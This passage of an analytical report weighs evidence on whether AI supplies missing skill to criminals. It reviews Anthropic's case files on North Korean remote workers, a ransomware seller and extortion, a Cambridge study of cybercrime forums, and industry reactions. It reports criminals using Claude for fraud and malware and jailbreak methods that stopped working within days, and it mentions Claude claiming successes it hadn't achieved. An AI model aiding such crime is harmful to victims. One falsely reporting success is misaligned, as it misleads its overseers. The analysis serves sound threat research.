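| Romance-scam bot | Users may not be native speakers | Language skill |
| Synthetic identity service | Nothing reliable, because of the duplicated text | None |
| Extortion (GTG-2002) | Gave Claude their own preferred methods | Productivity |
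| North Korean remote workers | Apparently can't code or write professionally without AI | Technical and language skill |
| Ransomware seller | Apparently can't write the product without AI | Technical skill |

None of the four fraud cases is good evidence that AI supplies missing technical skill. Anthropic rated two of the fraudsters as capable, but those ratings are questionable because it seems to have based them on tools that Claude helped to build. In the extortion case, Anthropic warns that a complex attack no longer implies a skilled attacker. By the same reasoning, a well-made card checker is weak evidence of its owner's skill.

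Discussing the extortion case, Jacob Klein, one of the report's authors, told The Verge that a sophisticated individual could now do what might once have taken a team. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes the interview.

### North Korean remote workers

The best evidence that AI can make up for missing technical skill comes from another kind of fraud, in which North Koreans take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities. Their wages help pay for the country's weapons programmes. The employer gets some work for its money, but from a person it didn't knowingly hire and may not legally pay.

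These workers used Claude to invent careers and portfolios, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to do the job. Anthropic divides their activity into four categories:

- 61% was frontend development, which is work on the parts of a website or app that users see.
- 26% was scripting and general programming.
- 10% was interview preparation.
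- 3% was backend development, which is work on the software that runs on a company's servers.

About 80% of the use was consistent with active employment, so the workers relied on Claude far more to keep jobs than to get them. Anthropic doesn't say how many people or accounts these percentages cover, beyond "a large number of accounts".

North Korea used to train such workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic argues that AI has effectively removed this limit, but it doesn't report the education of any worker it investigated or show that the number of workers has grown. Some of the workers it investigated could have had the old training and now use Claude because it is faster.

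The case that AI helps workers overcome language and cultural barriers is more straightforward. In Anthropic's simulated examples, one worker asks what a colleague's message about the first picnic of the season means, and another asks for help replying to a client. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, says in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* that North Korean workers are often cut off from the outside world culturally and technically. He thought AI could help them overcome those barriers and get jobs.

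### The ransomware seller

The ransomware seller, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-5004, was based in Britain and had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The three packages on offer cost $400, $800 and $1,200. Anthropic writes that the seller appeared unable to build the complex parts or fix faults without AI. In its announcement, Anthropic is more definite and describes a criminal with "only basic coding skills".

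If Anthropic is right, Claude enabled a weak programmer in Britain to develop ransomware and offer it for sale. AI-written malware often works poorly. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) reported that all five were also easy to detect. Anthropic's analysis, however, found the British seller's ransomware capable. It reports no sales or victims, so the case is evidence that AI can help less skilled people make ransomware, but doesn't show whether they can profit from it.

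Before this seller entered the market, other criminals were selling ready-made ransomware to people who couldn't write it. The seller's customers therefore didn't need AI to make up for their lack of skill.

### Does asking for help prove inability?

Anthropic infers what these people couldn't do mainly from what they asked Claude to do. That inference is risky, because experienced programmers also ask AI to write code they could write themselves.

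Criminals who rely heavily on AI can also have real expertise. Under the heading "No-code malware development campaign", Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking developer who relied heavily on Claude to write malware but had strong knowledge of how Windows works.

Some questions reveal more about a user's skill than requests for code do. In one simulated North Korean prompt, the user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, and in another, what an ordinary database address means. An expert in that area wouldn't need to ask. But a competent frontend developer might never have used Go, and several people may have shared an account. Anthropic also chose which examples to recreate, and presumably picked striking ones.

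Better evidence would compare the same person's work with and without AI. Investigators could look at a worker's programming before these models existed, or at what the ransomware seller did when Claude produced faulty code. Somebody who can't program often won't notice the fault, let alone repair it. Anthropic's remark that the seller couldn't fix problems alone is this kind of evidence, but the company gives no example. Its conclusion that both actors depended on AI is an inference, though it is plausible and probably true of some of the North Korean workers.

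### What criminals write on forums

A company's case files can show that AI helped particular people, but not how often it helps criminals in general. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for a wider effect in a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it), and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

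The researchers analysed about 3,200 of these threads by hand. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a computer model had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The language model selected about four-fifths of the sample, so the sample as a whole doesn't represent ordinary forum activity. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and used the random threads to correct for it. The imbalance is useful for the question of skill, though, because if beginners were succeeding with AI-written crime tools, threads about AI coding would be the obvious place to find them boasting.

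The researchers found very little evidence that AI lets less skilled people commit fraud. People who could already program used it to save time on ordinary tasks, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Several argued that a user needs to understand code to know what to ask for and to spot mistakes. Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted great interest, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn or to build working tools. The apparent makers of one such chatbot admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions.

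Hughes and colleagues also explain why AI made so little difference. The technical barrier was already low because beginners could buy a criminal service or copy a script. Running a criminal business depends more on administration, finding customers and getting paid than on technical skill. Beginners also wanted company and status from the forums, which a chatbot couldn't give them. AI companies' safeguards were a real obstacle too, since from late 2024 methods for getting around them usually stopped working within days or a week.

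AI had more effect on small-scale fraud and other low-profit schemes. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for advertising income, produce e-books, and run sexual or romantic chats under false identities. Some used it to handle more conversations at once, while others used AI pictures or cloned voices to make a few conversations more convincing. This still took a lot of work, and members warned that most people who tried it would fail. Some also complained that victims had become more suspicious or now preferred to talk to chatbots.

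The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and analysed a further sample of 575. Forum members had begun to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January. It still mainly helped people with existing skills, and newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Other members announced that they had finished a program with AI, then found they couldn't make money from it. Some of them may have been beginners who couldn't have written the program without AI.

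### What the forums miss

The study covers forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues say it offers little direct insight into how criminals use AI for fraud against companies and consumers, which seems to be the work of more professional groups. It would probably have missed the invite-only carding shop in Anthropic's report, and it doesn't cover what happens inside scam compounds.

The researchers argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, forum members would be selling tools and guides to one another. This is a reasonable test, but the trade may be happening outside those forums. The romance-scam bot was such a product, but it ran on Telegram and mainly in Chinese, while the study's search terms were in English apart from product names. The researchers accept that some criminal communities may have moved to Telegram and other services.

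The researchers found no credible forum accounts of AI discovering new software flaws. But Google reported in 2026 that hackers had used a language model to find one in a widely used web administration tool, according to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*. Google's researchers believed a criminal planned to exploit it on a large scale. People with the most valuable methods have good reason not to discuss them on an open forum.

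The study is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't enabled ordinary beginners on forums to start a new criminal career by mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about organised fraud.

### How far to trust the companies

Hughes and colleagues are wary of case studies from security companies and the security press, because their publishers have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They also point out that AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports. This is a strong objection to using Anthropic's cases to estimate how common AI-assisted crime is, but a weaker objection to the claim that the cases happened. The Anthropic report they cite is the November 2025 one on espionage, not the August one.

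Industry analysts accepted Anthropic's claims more readily. Forrester told security chiefs in 2025 that the barrier to developing ransomware had "disappeared" and that fraud was "no longer manual". One ransomware seller isn't enough evidence that the barrier has disappeared, and the bot's users still had to send their own messages, so their fraud was partly manual. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) also accepted that AI had lowered the barrier to cybercrime, and said that Anthropic's openness was winning it credibility with businesses.

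Forrester's later *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that security teams who dismiss AI companies' threat research will miss useful warnings, because only those companies can see how attackers use their models. It concedes that the reports are also marketing, meant to show customers that the company catches abuse. It concludes that attackers work faster by adding AI to familiar methods, but it doesn't repeat the claim that the skill barrier has disappeared.

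The scepticism Forrester had in mind mostly concerned the November report, in which Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. The Stack collected complaints that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has hit them. Murray (2025) made the same criticism in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. He also noted that the hackers had targeted about 30 organisations but succeeded against only a few, and that Claude had often claimed successes it hadn't achieved.

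These complaints apply only partly to the August report. For the ransomware seller, Anthropic published a website address, a contact address and copies of forum advertisements. It gave no comparable details for the North Korean case and almost none for the fraud cases. Indicators of compromise wouldn't settle the question of skill anyway, because a list of internet addresses may help a bank find an intruder but can't show whether the intruder knows how to program.

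Published criticism of the August report is harder to find. White's comments to the BBC come closest, though they didn't dispute the cases. White said AI wasn't yet creating entirely new crimewaves, and that many ransomware attacks still began with old tricks such as fraudulent emails. These comments agree fairly well with the forum study.

### Anthropic's stronger claim in 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tries to measure uplift, or how much more a person can do with AI than without it. For hacking, Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible and judges it by speed, scale and depth, though it doesn't explain what it means by depth. As an example of speed, one attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. As an example of scale, another took more than 2,100 such tokens, covering more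 than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

These figures measure attacks, not the attackers' skill. AI helps both a skilled hacker who works ten times faster and a beginner who can now break into a company, but only the beginner was previously held back by a lack of skill. Anthropic nevertheless draws a conclusion about skill, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opens with this claim, reporting that AI had removed state hackers' advantage over lone criminals.

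The evidence comes from hacking cases, and much of it concerns people who weren't obviously unskilled. One French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 political and related targets, which Anthropic says would once have required a team. The activist also built a custom scanning tool and developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw with Claude's help. Anthropic doesn't say what this person could do before using AI. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates, but one had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job.

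The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence that AI supplies missing knowledge. Anthropic writes that the operators often may not have understood the systems they broke into, and that they left the details to AI. But AI replaced only specialist knowledge, because the operators already knew how to run an extortion business.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic separates a user's expertise from Claude's contribution, judging, for instance, that Claude's help to a researcher working on bird flu was mainly clerical. It makes no such assessment of GTG-15001, a dating-app studio and the only case in the report's scams and fraud category. Anthropic says the case reflects both "the reach and the limitations" of AI in fraud. The studio could already build apps and disguise them from app-store reviewers, so Claude mostly replaced labour.

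A financially motivated hacker in the report, GTG-50020, also automated the creation of verified exchange and marketplace accounts, which are useful for fraud. This person had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms, so AI again seems to have made a skilled criminal more productive rather than supplied missing skill.

Anthropic adds that people in its hacking cases were still heavily involved in choosing targets and making money from the results. A beginner who wants to commit fraud would have to learn both.
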